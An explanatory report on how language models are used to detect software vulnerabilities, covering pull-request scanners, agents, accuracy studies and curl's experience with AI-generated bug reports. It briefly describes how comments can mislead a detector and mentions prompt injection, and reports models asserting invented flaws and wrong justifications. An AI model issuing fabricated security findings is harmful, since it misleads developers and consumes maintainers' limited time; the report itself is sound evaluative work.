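# Security of language-model vulnerability detection in software development: unreliable findings, prompt injection and defences

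## How are language models used to find security flaws in software?

Language-model vulnerability detection uses large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge whether code contains vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, for instance to read another customer's records or run commands on a company's server. Software teams have long searched for vulnerabilities with human reviewers and rule-based programs. They now also use language models to review proposed changes, search whole code bases and sort the warnings that older tools produce. A detector is any system in which a language model judges whether code is vulnerable or malicious.

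Much of the demand comes from the volume of new code, a growing share of which language models write. ArmorCode, a security vendor, surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, and 40% said their top software security challenge was the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). PullFlow, which sells code-review software, estimated that one in seven proposed code changes involved some AI-based review by late 2025, a figure cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reviewers. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, so they are better evidence of a trend than of its exact size.

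### Flaws, catalogues and pipelines

Engineers use two public catalogues to refer to software flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in particular products, and each entry has a number that begins with a year. For example, CVE-2024-56143 is a flaw in strapi, an open-source system for managing website content, that let people use specially crafted requests to reach data they had no right to see. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of flaw. CWE-476 is the null-pointer dereference, in which a program follows a memory reference that points to nothing and usually crashes. CWE-89 is SQL injection, which ranks second in the Top 25 list of dangerous weaknesses that Alexopoulos and colleagues used to choose their test cases.

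Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which also stores every earlier version. To propose a change, someone opens a pull request, which reviewers then assess. It contains the changed lines (the diff), a title, a written description and commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each saved step. If the reviewers accept the change, they merge it into the default branch, the main version of the project. A development pipeline, often abbreviated CI/CD, runs automated steps that build, test, review and release the code. Project owners can set the pipeline to refuse a merge when a given check fails, so a detector can either block changes or only give advice.

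The older automatic tool in this pipeline is the static analyser, a rule-based program that looks for flaws in source code without running it. Engineers also call this method SAST. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, makes a static analyser called CodeQL.

### One login function, two kinds of analysis

The following Python function checks a visitor's name and password against a database.

```python
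def login(request, db):
    name = request.form["name"]
    password = request.form["password"]
    query = ("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

SQL is the language in which programs address databases, and the function builds an SQL command by joining strings. It places whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks. A visitor who includes a quotation mark in the name ends the quoted text early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as part of the command. With suitable input an attacker can log in without a valid password. The standard repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input remains data whatever characters it contains:

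```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, password)).fetchone()
```

A static analyser such as CodeQL turns the source text into a structured model of the program, with its assignments, calls and flows of data, and runs queries against that model. The query for SQL injection starts from a list of untrusted sources, which includes `request.form`, and a list of dangerous destinations, which includes `db.execute`. It follows the value from the form into `name`, from `name` into `query`, and from `query` into the database call. Nothing on that path makes the input harmless, so the analyser raises an alert at the database call and shows the path. In the repaired version, the input no longer flows into the command text, and the alert disappears. The analyser raises the same alert every time it runs on the same code, and comments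 beside the code don't affect the result.

The weakness of this method is that if a source is missing from its lists, the analyser has no path to follow and reports nothing. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) describes a change that closed one such gap. The release added the inputs of handlers in Razor Pages, a way of building web pages in the language C#, to the untrusted sources, so the SQL injection query could detect flaws that start there. CodeQL does not cover PHP at all, so it would report nothing about the same login function written in PHP.

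A language model receives the function as text, with an instruction to look for vulnerabilities, and generates an answer. It needs no list of sources. SQL queries built by joining strings are common in training data, and a capable model will probably identify the flaw, explain how an attacker would use it and write the parameterised version. It may add that the function compares passwords in plain text, which suggests that the database stores them that way, a separate weakness that no SQL injection rule covers. It can also detect that something is missing. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, told Help Net Security in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that language models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing from one web address of an application but present on similar ones.

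The model is flexible, but it does not necessarily trace the data step by step, and two runs on the same code can produce different findings. It also reads comments, names and documentation, which have no effect on the program. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), a study of attacks on detectors, distinguishes this natural-language channel from the formal channel, which determines what the computer does. For example, a comment above the login function might state that an earlier component has already cleaned the visitor's input. If true, the comment helps the model avoid a false alarm. The static analyser ignores the comment whether or not it is true.

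### Models that classify a function

The simplest detector takes a function and returns a verdict, vulnerable or not, usually with an explanation. Given only the login function, it has to judge without seeing the rest of the application. Wu and Nita-Rotaru selected four research systems that work on newly written C and C++ functions and differ mainly in what supports the verdict. OpenVul is a small model, with about four billion parameters, trained specifically for vulnerability detection. VulnLLM-R is a general model of seven billion parameters, trained further on written examples of security reasoning. Companies that must keep their code in-house can run models of this size on their own machines.

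Vul-RAG adds retrieval to a general model, GPT-4o-mini, without changing the model itself. It searches a collection of past CVE cases for functions that resemble the one under test, and the model compares the new function with both the vulnerable and the repaired versions. VulTrial gives several instances of GPT-4o separate roles in a debate over possible flaws. A "review board", also made of model instances, then decides the verdict.

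A team can show such a verdict to a developer or let it block code in the pipeline, as Wu and Nita-Rotaru assumed in their attack model. GitHub already uses a classifier to block code, but for a much narrower task. It built a small language model to recognise passwords that developers left in their code by mistake, as Help Net Security reported in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). The model reads the text around each suspected password and labels a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. Its results feed push protection, a check that can stop code before it enters the repository's history. A false alarm immediately interrupts a developer's work, so the people who build such a check have to keep false alarms rare.

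### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer examines a pull request and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Alexopoulos and colleagues reproduce the configuration that the strapi project uses with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. When a contributor opens a pull request or marks it ready, GitHub starts a temporary machine, copies the repository onto it and launches Claude Code with a prompt that the project's developers wrote. Following this prompt, Claude Code reviews the code's quality and security, including whether the code checks its input and whether its login logic is sound, and posts its results as comments on the pull request. Such reviewers can also search other project files, inspect earlier changes and search the web.

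If a contributor submitted the login function in a pull request, the reviewer would see the new code and the contributor's description of it. The description may explain a choice that looks odd in the diff, but it comes from the person whose work is under review.

CodeRabbit is a specialised commercial code reviewer. Projects install it as an app and configure it through a web page or a settings file, but they cannot access its internal workings. Its comments alone do not block a merge. On Azure DevOps Server, a Microsoft product for hosting code, CodeRabbit says that blocking requires a separate branch policy tied to its security check. The project's administrators therefore decide whether the model's findings can block a merge.

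Several AI reviewers can also examine the same change. GitHub's Copilot code review does this in three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The Lite tier runs four reviewers independently, groups their reports and publishes a comment only when enough of them flag the same issue. This removes many mistaken reports, but also any real bug that only one reviewer spotted. The Balanced tier has three reviewers and a fourth model that checks their findings and can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, a reviewer reported that an app would crash if a product was missing, but the checking model found a separate file that already handled missing products, which was grounds for dropping the warning.

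### Models that sort alerts

A language model can also check the alerts that a static analyser produces. The model receives each alert with the code along the reported path and judges whether that path can occur in the real program. LLM4PFA, a research system that Wu and Nita-Rotaru list, validates CodeQL alerts in this way and does not search for flaws on its own.

Suppose CodeQL flags the login function, but the only code that calls it is an internal test with two fixed names. No outsider can reach the database call, so a model that reads the calling code could recommend closing the alert. The output is a shorter or reordered list of alerts for a person to review. This can cut false alarms, but it cannot find flaws that the analyser missed. If the model wrongly concludes that the input has been cleaned, it also dismisses a correct alert, and a developer who sees only the filtered list never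 learns of the flaw.

### Agents that explore a repository

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as reading files or running commands, over several steps. GitHub's Security Lab uses agents to audit open-source software. According to Stöckli, before looking for flaws the agents list the program's components, its entry points (the functions and web addresses through which data can come in) and the actions open to users. For most of these, they also record what the software is meant to do. Running commands may be the whole purpose of a library, but it is a vulnerability if it is an unintended side effect. An attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function that runs the commands. The team splits the audit into narrow tasks and discards instructions that bring no measurable benefit, because too many can now restrict a model's search. A researcher checks every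 result before the team sends anything to the software's maintainers.

Codex Security, an agent from OpenAI, also tests the flaws it suspects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026), the agent works from a threat model, a description of what the system exposes and how someone might attack it. It uses this description to search the code and ranks possible flaws by likely impact. It then tries them out in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm, and proposes a patch for those it confirms. An agent of this type could test the login function by starting the application, submitting a name that contains a quotation mark and observing whether the database returns an error or the login succeeds. The result is stronger evidence than a judgement based only on reading the code, but getting it requires giving the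 model permission to run programs.

GitHub offers a lighter version to ordinary projects. Its changelog entry of 28 October, *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), describes an agent that explores the latest version of the default branch and concentrates on the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities. Each scan has a fixed time limit, so the agent may not have examined every file even if it finds nothing. It skips problems that CodeQL already reports, and its alerts join the same list for developers to assign and fix. An alert stays open after developers merge a fix, until someone runs a new scan. These agents mostly examine code that a project has already accepted, so their findings give people a list of problems to fix but cannot stop that code from being merged.

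### Scanners for malicious packages

A package is a ready-made piece of software that other programs import, typically from a public registry. Scanners for malicious packages look for code meant to do harm, while the other detectors look for mistakes like the careless one in the login function. A malicious package may contain no programming error and do exactly what its author intended, such as collecting passwords and sending them to a stranger's server. For example, Alexopoulos and colleagues recall that a trusted maintainer planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, under cover of routine maintenance.

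A model that checks packages for malicious code can read a package's source files, its installation scripts, and metadata such as the author and version history. It returns an assessment of the package's behaviour and the passages that look suspicious. A registry operator, or a company that screens what its developers install, may pass the assessment to an analyst or use it to hold the package back. Another method is to look packages up in a list of known problems, as GitHub's Copilot coding agent does when it compares new packages with the GitHub Advisory Database. This method cannot detect a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

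### Measuring accuracy

A detector can report a flaw that does not exist (a false positive) or fail to report a real one (a false negative, or miss). The invented counts below describe a detector that has examined 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed.

| | Detector reports a flaw | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed functions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound functions | 95 | 855 | 950 |

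Suppose a detector checks 1,000 functions, 50 of which have a flaw, and flags 40 of the flawed functions and 95 of the sound ones. Recall is the share of flawed functions that it flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Recall alone means little, because a detector that flags every function has a recall of 100%.

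Precision also depends on how common flaws are, so a figure from a balanced test, with about as many flawed samples as sound ones, does not apply to a working repository. If half of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 400 correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. If only one function in a thousand were flawed, precision would fall below 1%. Research datasets are often nearly balanced. Alexopoulos and colleagues, for example, tested models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, whereas OpenAI reported critical findings in fewer than one in a thousand of the code changes that Codex Security scanned.

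Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real repository contains. Researchers therefore use past CVE entries, treating the file before the repair as vulnerable and the file after it as sound. A detector may flag the vulnerable file for an unrelated and perhaps imaginary problem, so Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the actual repairs. The "sound" file may also contain another flaw that nobody has catalogued. Companies' figures often cover bugs of every kind, as does GitHub's report that 75% of the Balanced tier's comments pointed to real issues, so they may not hold for vulnerabilities.

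### What was in use by late 2026

GitHub took its main detector for pull requests from internal trial to general release within the year. In March the company said that the trial had processed more than 170,000 findings in 30 days and that over 80% of developers' feedback was positive, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* (2026). Developers can approve of a finding without proving the flaw real, so that percentage does not measure precision. A public preview followed on 14 July, which still required a licence for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and an active CodeQL setup, according to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026). By the general release on 15 October, GitHub had dropped both requirements and renamed the feature AI Scan.

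GitHub's AI Scan for pull requests covers languages and file types that CodeQL does not, including PHP, shell scripts and server configuration files. Its documentation, *AI Scan for pull requests*, lists nine categories of finding. One is SQL built unsafely from strings, so the PHP version of the login function falls within the scanner's scope. The scanner reads the changed code and may search the rest of the repository for context. It uses GitHub's own prompts and ignores the instruction files that projects write for coding assistants. A separate GitHub scanner checks applications that contain language models for risks such as prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

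OpenAI opened Codex Security to paying customers as a research preview in March, a few weeks after Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security. At the time, Clubic's *GitHub veut éliminer les failles avant chaque mise en prod* contrasted these tools, which analysed whole repositories after the fact, with GitHub's checks on each proposed change. GitHub now scans repositories as well, and it is testing a more thorough Deep Scan for releases and audits with selected customers. CodeRabbit reviews pull requests and also scans committed code on four hosting services. The add-on that runs Claude Code inside GitHub's pipelines had 8,100 stars in June, compared with 2,000 for Google's equivalent and 1,000 for OpenAI's. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, so they indicate interest and do not count installations.

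Cost limits how often a team can use the more thorough tools. In GitHub's tests of Copilot code review, the median review cost $0.19 in the Lite tier and $7.90 in the Max tier, which uses eight reviewers across three models. The median review took about four minutes in Lite and 12 in Max. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a last pass before a merge.

GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes AI Scan's findings on pull requests as advisory. They do not fail the code scanning check, and project owners cannot use them in the rules that block a merge. The documentation says "cannot yet", so this may change. AI Scan also does not run on pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository through which outsiders usually offer changes to an open-source project. Code from the contributors a project knows least can therefore be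 scanned only after a maintainer has merged it, and only if someone then starts a scan of the whole repository.

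## How often are their findings wrong when no one is attacking?

GitHub keeps AI Scan's findings advisory, so a person still has to decide what to do with each one. The amount of work this takes and the number of flaws that still get through depend on how well a detector handles code that nobody has prepared to fool it.

A detector can fail on such code in four ways. The first two are false alarms and misses, which are the only failures that many published accuracy figures count. A false alarm that rests on an invented or incorrect claim about the code is a hallucinated finding. For example, a detector may report SQL injection in the repaired login function because it wrongly claims that the database ignores the placeholders. Third, a detector may correctly call the original function vulnerable but give a wrong reason, such as a supposed crash when the query returns no rows. A developer who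 follows that explanation repairs the wrong thing. Fourth, a detector may report the injection one day and miss it the next, even though the code hasn't changed.

### The same file before and after its repair

Alexopoulos and colleagues took 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files from CrossVul, a public collection of open-source files from before and after security fixes. The flaws were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser), and reading or writing outside a block of memory in C. The median file had 707 lines and the median fix changed five of them, so the two versions of a file were almost identical. Six models each received one whole file at a time. Prompt wording changed the answers considerably, and the results below come from a neutral prompt that gave no hint about whether the code was safe.

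| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 |

Five of the six models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged at least 88% of the patched files, so their high recall is misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised fewer alerts but was no better at telling the versions apart, since it flagged the same share of both. Only Claude Opus 4.5 flagged a noticeably larger share of vulnerable files than of patched ones, and the difference was still small, at eight percentage points.

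### What the false alarms get wrong

The researchers then checked 240 alerts on patched files by hand, 40 from each model, and judged 181 of them (75%) to be false. A false alarm could have more than one cause. In 40% of them, the model had overlooked a protection in the file itself. GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged a memory access although the project had its own macro to check the bounds. In 39%, the model made factually wrong claims about what the code does. In 19%, it treated a value as attacker-controlled without good grounds, and among alerts about injection flaws the share was 32%. In 13%, it flagged a function with a reputation for being risky without considering how the program used it, and in 9% it overlooked a protection that the surrounding framework provides.

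One of the wrong claims concerned ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. Its code multiplies the width and height of an image as follows:

```c
(MagickSizeType) width*height
```

Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly reported an integer overflow in code that multiplies an image's width by its height. Both have the type `size_t`, which holds only 32 bits on some machines, but the code converts the width to `MagickSizeType`, a 64-bit type. C applies this conversion before the multiplication, so the multiplication takes place in 64 bits and does not overflow. The report claimed that the conversion came afterwards. If it did, an image 70,000 pixels wide and 70,000 high would cause an overflow on a 32-bit machine, because the product, 4.9 billion, exceeds the 32-bit maximum of about 4.29 billion. The program would then continue with a much smaller number and might reserve too little memory. Flaws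 of this kind do occur and are dangerous, and a reviewer who does not remember C's order of operations could easily accept the report.

The other 59 alerts pointed to real bugs, unrelated to the catalogued flaw, that the projects' developers later fixed. In OpenJPEG, an image library, Claude Opus 4.5 found a call that reads text into a fixed-size buffer without a length limit. Alerts like these made up 25% of those checked on average and 57.5% (23 of 40) for Claude Opus 4.5. The table's figures for patched files are therefore upper limits on the false-alarm rate. If the same share of all Claude Opus 4.5's alerts on patched files pointed to real bugs, its false-alarm rate would fall from 88% to roughly 37%. This estimate rests on a sample of 40, but it separates the newest model in the test from GPT-4o-mini much more clearly than the table does.

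### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The high detection rates on vulnerable files also overstate how often the models identify the real flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared each explanation with the actual repair and found that between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the correct verdicts had an incorrect justification. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95.7% of the vulnerable files and named the real flaw in 54% of those detections, or about 52% of all vulnerable files. The same calculation gives about 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 20% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

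Some of the "incorrect" explanations may have described other real bugs, as the alerts on patched files did. But they still missed the catalogued flaw, and the usual scoring method counts them as successes. A developer who receives such an alert may investigate the wrong lines, find nothing and close the alert without fixing the real flaw.

### When few files are vulnerable

The test set was half vulnerable. Suppose instead that a company scans 1,000 files, that 50 of them (5%) contain the kind of flaw it is looking for, and that the detector behaves as Claude Opus 4.5 did. It flags 95.7% of the 50 vulnerable files, about 48. It also flags 88% of the other 950, which is 836. Of 884 alerts in total, 48 fall on vulnerable files:

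precision = (0.05 × 0.957) / (0.05 × 0.957 + 0.95 × 0.88) ≈ 5.4%

An alert gives almost no information, because 5% of files chosen at random would be vulnerable anyway. The absence of an alert gives a little more, since roughly two of the about 116 unflagged files are vulnerable, or just under 2%. Only about half of the correct verdicts come with the right reason, so about 26 of the 884 alerts would describe the actual flaw.

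The calculation counts an alert about any other real bug as false. If 57.5% of the 836 alerts pointed to such bugs, about 480 of the 950 supposedly sound files would contain one. That may be true of old C and PHP files that researchers picked because they once had a vulnerability. It is less plausible for a typical code base, and a team looking for SQL injection may not want hundreds of reports about other defects.

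Detectors may do better in real deployments for several reasons. The patched files were unusually hard cases because each was within a few lines of a vulnerable version, and a detector may well raise fewer alarms on code that never had a problem. The models had a single file and a single attempt, whereas an agent can open the function that supplies a value or search for the code that checks it. Commercial products also discard many findings before a developer sees them, as GitHub's Copilot code review does when it compares several reviewers. Anthropic has released several models since Claude Opus 4.5, and these may be more accurate. However, flawed changes are probably much rarer than 5% in a well-run project, which lowers precision further.

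### What a model cannot see in a single file

Models do poorly on isolated code partly because they lack context. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, illustrate this with CVE-2017-7875. The flawed function collects a message in pieces and keeps the total length in a variable that cannot hold more than 65,535. A longer message makes the count wrap around to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and the next write runs past the end of that memory. The fix gives the variable a larger type.

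The researchers gave GPT-4o only the repaired function. GPT-4o flagged the risk that `erealloc`, the function that reserves the memory, might fail and return nothing, which would make the next line misbehave. Standard memory functions can fail this way, so the warning was reasonable. But this project's own `erealloc` ends the program if it cannot get memory. The verdict was wrong because the researchers had not included that definition, and a human expert would have had the same difficulty without it.

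GPT-4o also judged the flawed version, this time with the code of `erealloc` included. It answered that the function was vulnerable, which matched the label, but its reason was that the incoming text might be shorter than 12 bytes. That reason is wrong because the text in the real program is always at least 12 bytes long, but a benchmark that compares only verdicts would count the answer as correct.

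To correct for both effects, Li, Xu and colleagues built a test called CORRECT, with 2,000 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. They supplied the functions that the tested code calls, down to two levels, and the relevant type definitions. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation named the real cause. On isolated functions, nearly all of the 13 models had a precision between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing. (Claude Opus 4.5's precision on CrossVul works out at about 0.52.) Under CORRECT's stricter scoring, the largest models had a precision close to 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of 67% and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Recall stayed at about half.

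The prompts behind the rise in precision from 0.5 to 0.8 marked the lines related to the known flaw as potentially relevant and told the model to analyse only those lines. Nobody can give that hint for a flaw that has not yet been found. The scoring also left out unrelated alarms. If a model flagged a repaired function for some other reason, the researchers told it to disregard that reason and look again, for up to four rounds. Only an alarm about the flaw that the developers had just fixed counted against it. The test therefore shows that large models can usually recognise a repair when they have the surrounding code and know where to look. It does not measure how many unfounded alerts a developer would receive, so the rise in precision does not mean that context removes most false alarms.

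Li, Xu and colleagues also read cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed about repaired code. DeepSeek-R1, unlike DeepSeek-V3 by default, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It was wrong in 21 of these cases. It ignored the repair in only two of them. In the other 19 it discussed the repair but wrongly concluded that it was insufficient, and in six of those it had already reached the correct answer before reversing it. More reasoning also helped only modestly elsewhere. When OpenAI's o3-mini produced five times as much reasoning, its accuracy rose by less than five percentage points.

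### Agents that search whole repositories

An agent can fetch the missing context itself, and the results improve, though unevenly. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five specialised research systems and four static analysers on whole projects in C, C++ and Java. The first part used 265 known vulnerabilities and credited a tool only if it reported where in the code the flaw was, which rules out most lucky guesses. In the second part, the tools searched recent versions of 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of Linux, and the researchers assessed whether the warnings were true.

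| Tool | Known flaws found | Warnings assessed in live projects | Of these, false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 103 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 829 | 704 (85%) |

The two agents found far more of the known flaws than CodeQL did. Claude Code found more flaws than Codex, but nearly four in five of its warnings were wrong, compared with one in five for Codex. Codex used its tools about 32 times for every warning it reported, compared with 21 for Claude Code, and Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute part of its lower false-alarm rate to that extra checking. Codex also reported fewer than two warnings per project on average. Nobody knows how many flaws the live projects contain, so Codex may have achieved its low false-alarm rate by leaving real flaws unreported.

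Codex judged whether the warnings in the live projects were true, including its own. People rechecked 621 of its judgements and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five "true" and five "false" judgements per tool and repository, which would include most of the few warnings Codex produced, so bias towards its own warnings alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. However, each configuration ran only once, and 44 warnings are a small sample for calculating a percentage.

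The specialised systems did worse than the general agents in most categories. RepoAudit, which traces paths through a repository, found only two of the 110 C and C++ flaws, even with GPT-5.4. It looks for a fixed list of functions that reserve and release memory, but most projects define their own. Replacing an older model with GPT-5.4 hardly raised the recall of these systems, because their fixed procedures limit which code the model receives.

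Unfamiliar functions were also the agents' main problem. In the C and C++ projects, 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 occurred because the agent did not recognise what a project's own functions did or did not examine the relevant calls. In one case, a Linux function reserved memory through `nlmsg_new` and then returned early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file, which had more than 17,000 lines, for likely names, but neither picked out `nlmsg_new`. When the researchers gave the agents a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. CodeQL's rose from 6% to 56% with the same list. A team that knows its own code could supply such a list, so this cause of error, unlike most, has an obvious remedy.

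The false alarms resemble those in single files but span more code. In 43 of its 103 false alarms, Claude Code mistook a harmless operation for a dangerous one, and in 20 it stopped before reaching the relevant code in another function. In one of these, it reported a memory leak because a Linux function can fail halfway and return without releasing a block of memory, but the calling function detects the failure and releases the block. Another detector combined two functions of the text editor Vim into a single sequence of events, although one exists only in the Windows version and the other only in the version for the Haiku operating system.

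Static analysers also make mistakes of this kind, and repeat them mechanically. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about missing null checks in gpac, a multimedia project. Of these, 4,827 arose because the project's functions never return null when used as intended, so the developers don't check for it. Once a team understands the cause, it can suppress thousands of identical warnings with a single rule. Language models' false alarms vary more, so people have to read them one by one.

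### Different answers to the same code

A language model's findings vary from run to run, unlike a static analyser's, because the model generates text by choosing each next piece at random from a set of likely candidates. An agent makes hundreds of such choices when it decides which file to open or what to search for. *Agentic Security*, a 2026 paper on tools that test systems by attacking them, gives an upper limit on the probability that two runs agree on every decision. If a run has L decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the limit is κ^L. With κ at 0.99, that is 37% for 100 decisions and 0.7% for 500.

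Users can lower the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose the most likely candidate more often, but some variation remains. *Agentic Security* instead recommends taking decisions away from the model, for example by using fixed rules to choose which files to scan. In the formula, halving the number of decisions has about the same effect as halving the chance that each one changes, but a decision made by a fixed rule cannot vary at all. The limit applies only to the steps a run takes, since two runs can read files in a different order and still report the same flaws.

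Repeated scans of the same code can give different results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten runs of the same scan on one version of Pillow, an image library for Python, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together the runs flagged 243 places in the code, but only 56 of these appeared in every run. On average, three runs covered 76% of the 243 places and five covered 86%. For one group of five flaws, a typical run reported one, while the ten runs together reported four. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

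Newer and larger models are also inconsistent from run to run. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts through a detection and repair pipeline ten times each, with four Claude models including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. On average, 81% of the runs for a prompt agreed with the most common verdict, but only about eight of the 26 prompts produced the same verdict all ten times. These figures describe the whole pipeline, so some of the variation may have arisen outside the detection step. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on real web plugins, and none gave consistent results over three runs. Gemini came close, while several others were about as consistent as a coin toss in finding the known vulnerability.

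Correct findings seem to recur more often than doubtful ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. They compared the reports with 44 findings from Snyk Code, the static analyser that their employer sells. In 134 of the 158 cases where a configuration found one of those 44 at least once, it found it in every run. The configurations also produced 161 findings that were not among the 44, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. The number of these additional findings depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, none of which were one-offs, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, including 37 one-offs.

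A finding that recurs in every run of a detector can still be wrong, as two cases from the same benchmark show. In one project, a function called `dbQuery` received an SQL command built from a visitor's input, much like the login function. All 25 runs reported SQL injection, but the function only printed the command and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had not found, and there the models were probably right. Telling the two cases apart required reading the code of the function that received the command. Models can also miss the same problems in every run. In the largest project, none of the five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort reported any of the places where Snyk Code had found that an attacker might reach files outside the intended folder.

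Snyk's benchmark measures agreement with Snyk's own product, which scores 100% by definition, so the models' overall scores are weak evidence of their accuracy. The comparison between repeated runs is more useful because it does not depend on the product being right.

### Wrong labels and remembered bugs

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires knowing which code is flawed. Researchers often build large datasets automatically, by labelling every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable. Developers tend to tidy up unrelated code in the same commit, so those functions are labelled vulnerable too. A 2023 audit by Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in such datasets were inaccurate. If 71% of the functions labelled vulnerable are sound, a flawless detector would flag only the other 29% and appear to miss the rest. A model trained on the same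 labels would learn their mistakes and might score higher than the flawless detector.

Careful selection reduces labelling errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues used only fixes that changed a single file, and Li, Xu and colleagues checked 50 of their own pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. But the label "patched" covers only the one flaw that the fix removed, and 59 of the 240 alerts were genuine bugs. This lowers the scores of stronger models most, because they find more of the unlabelled bugs and conventional scoring counts each one as a false alarm.

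Memorisation inflates the models' results. CVE entries, their fixes and discussions of them are public, and models train on large amounts of public text. A model may therefore recognise a famous flaw from 2017 without being able to find a similar one in code a company wrote last week. Alexopoulos and colleagues withheld file names, project names and commit messages to prevent the model from looking up known flaws, but they could not rule out that it recognised the code itself.

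As a further precaution, Li, Jiang and colleagues used versions newer than the models' training data for 21 of their 24 live projects. The training data for the two agents' models ran up to August 2025, although much of the code in the newer versions was older than that. The researchers also read the agents' working logs and found no sign that the agents relied on CVE records, but a model can recognise code without mentioning it in a log. The newer versions help only with measuring false alarms. The recall figures of 62% and 72% come entirely from published vulnerabilities, so they may overstate how many unknown flaws the same agents would find.

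## What do false findings cost, and how can a finding be checked?

Someone has to investigate every finding that reaches a project, whether or not the flaw exists. The most detailed public record of this work comes from curl, an open-source program and library that transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the vulnerability reports it receives. In 2025, many of these reports described flaws that a language model had invented. By the spring of 2026, most reports were sound, but the maintainers could hardly keep up with the number of them.

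### Curl and its bug bounty

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, but the quality of the reports was falling. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", worthless reports written by language models, and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities.

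Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine vulnerability in 20 reports, the team put roughly 30 to 230 hours into the other 19 for every vulnerability it confirmed. Some of those 19 may have pointed to ordinary bugs, so not all of that time was necessarily wasted. But most members work on curl part-time, and a single bad report could take up all of a member's time for the week, which Stenberg noted might be only three hours.

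In January 2026 curl's bug bounty program received seven submissions within sixteen hours. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, none of the 20 submissions since New Year described a vulnerability, though some identified real bugs. Curl ended the bounty on 1 February.

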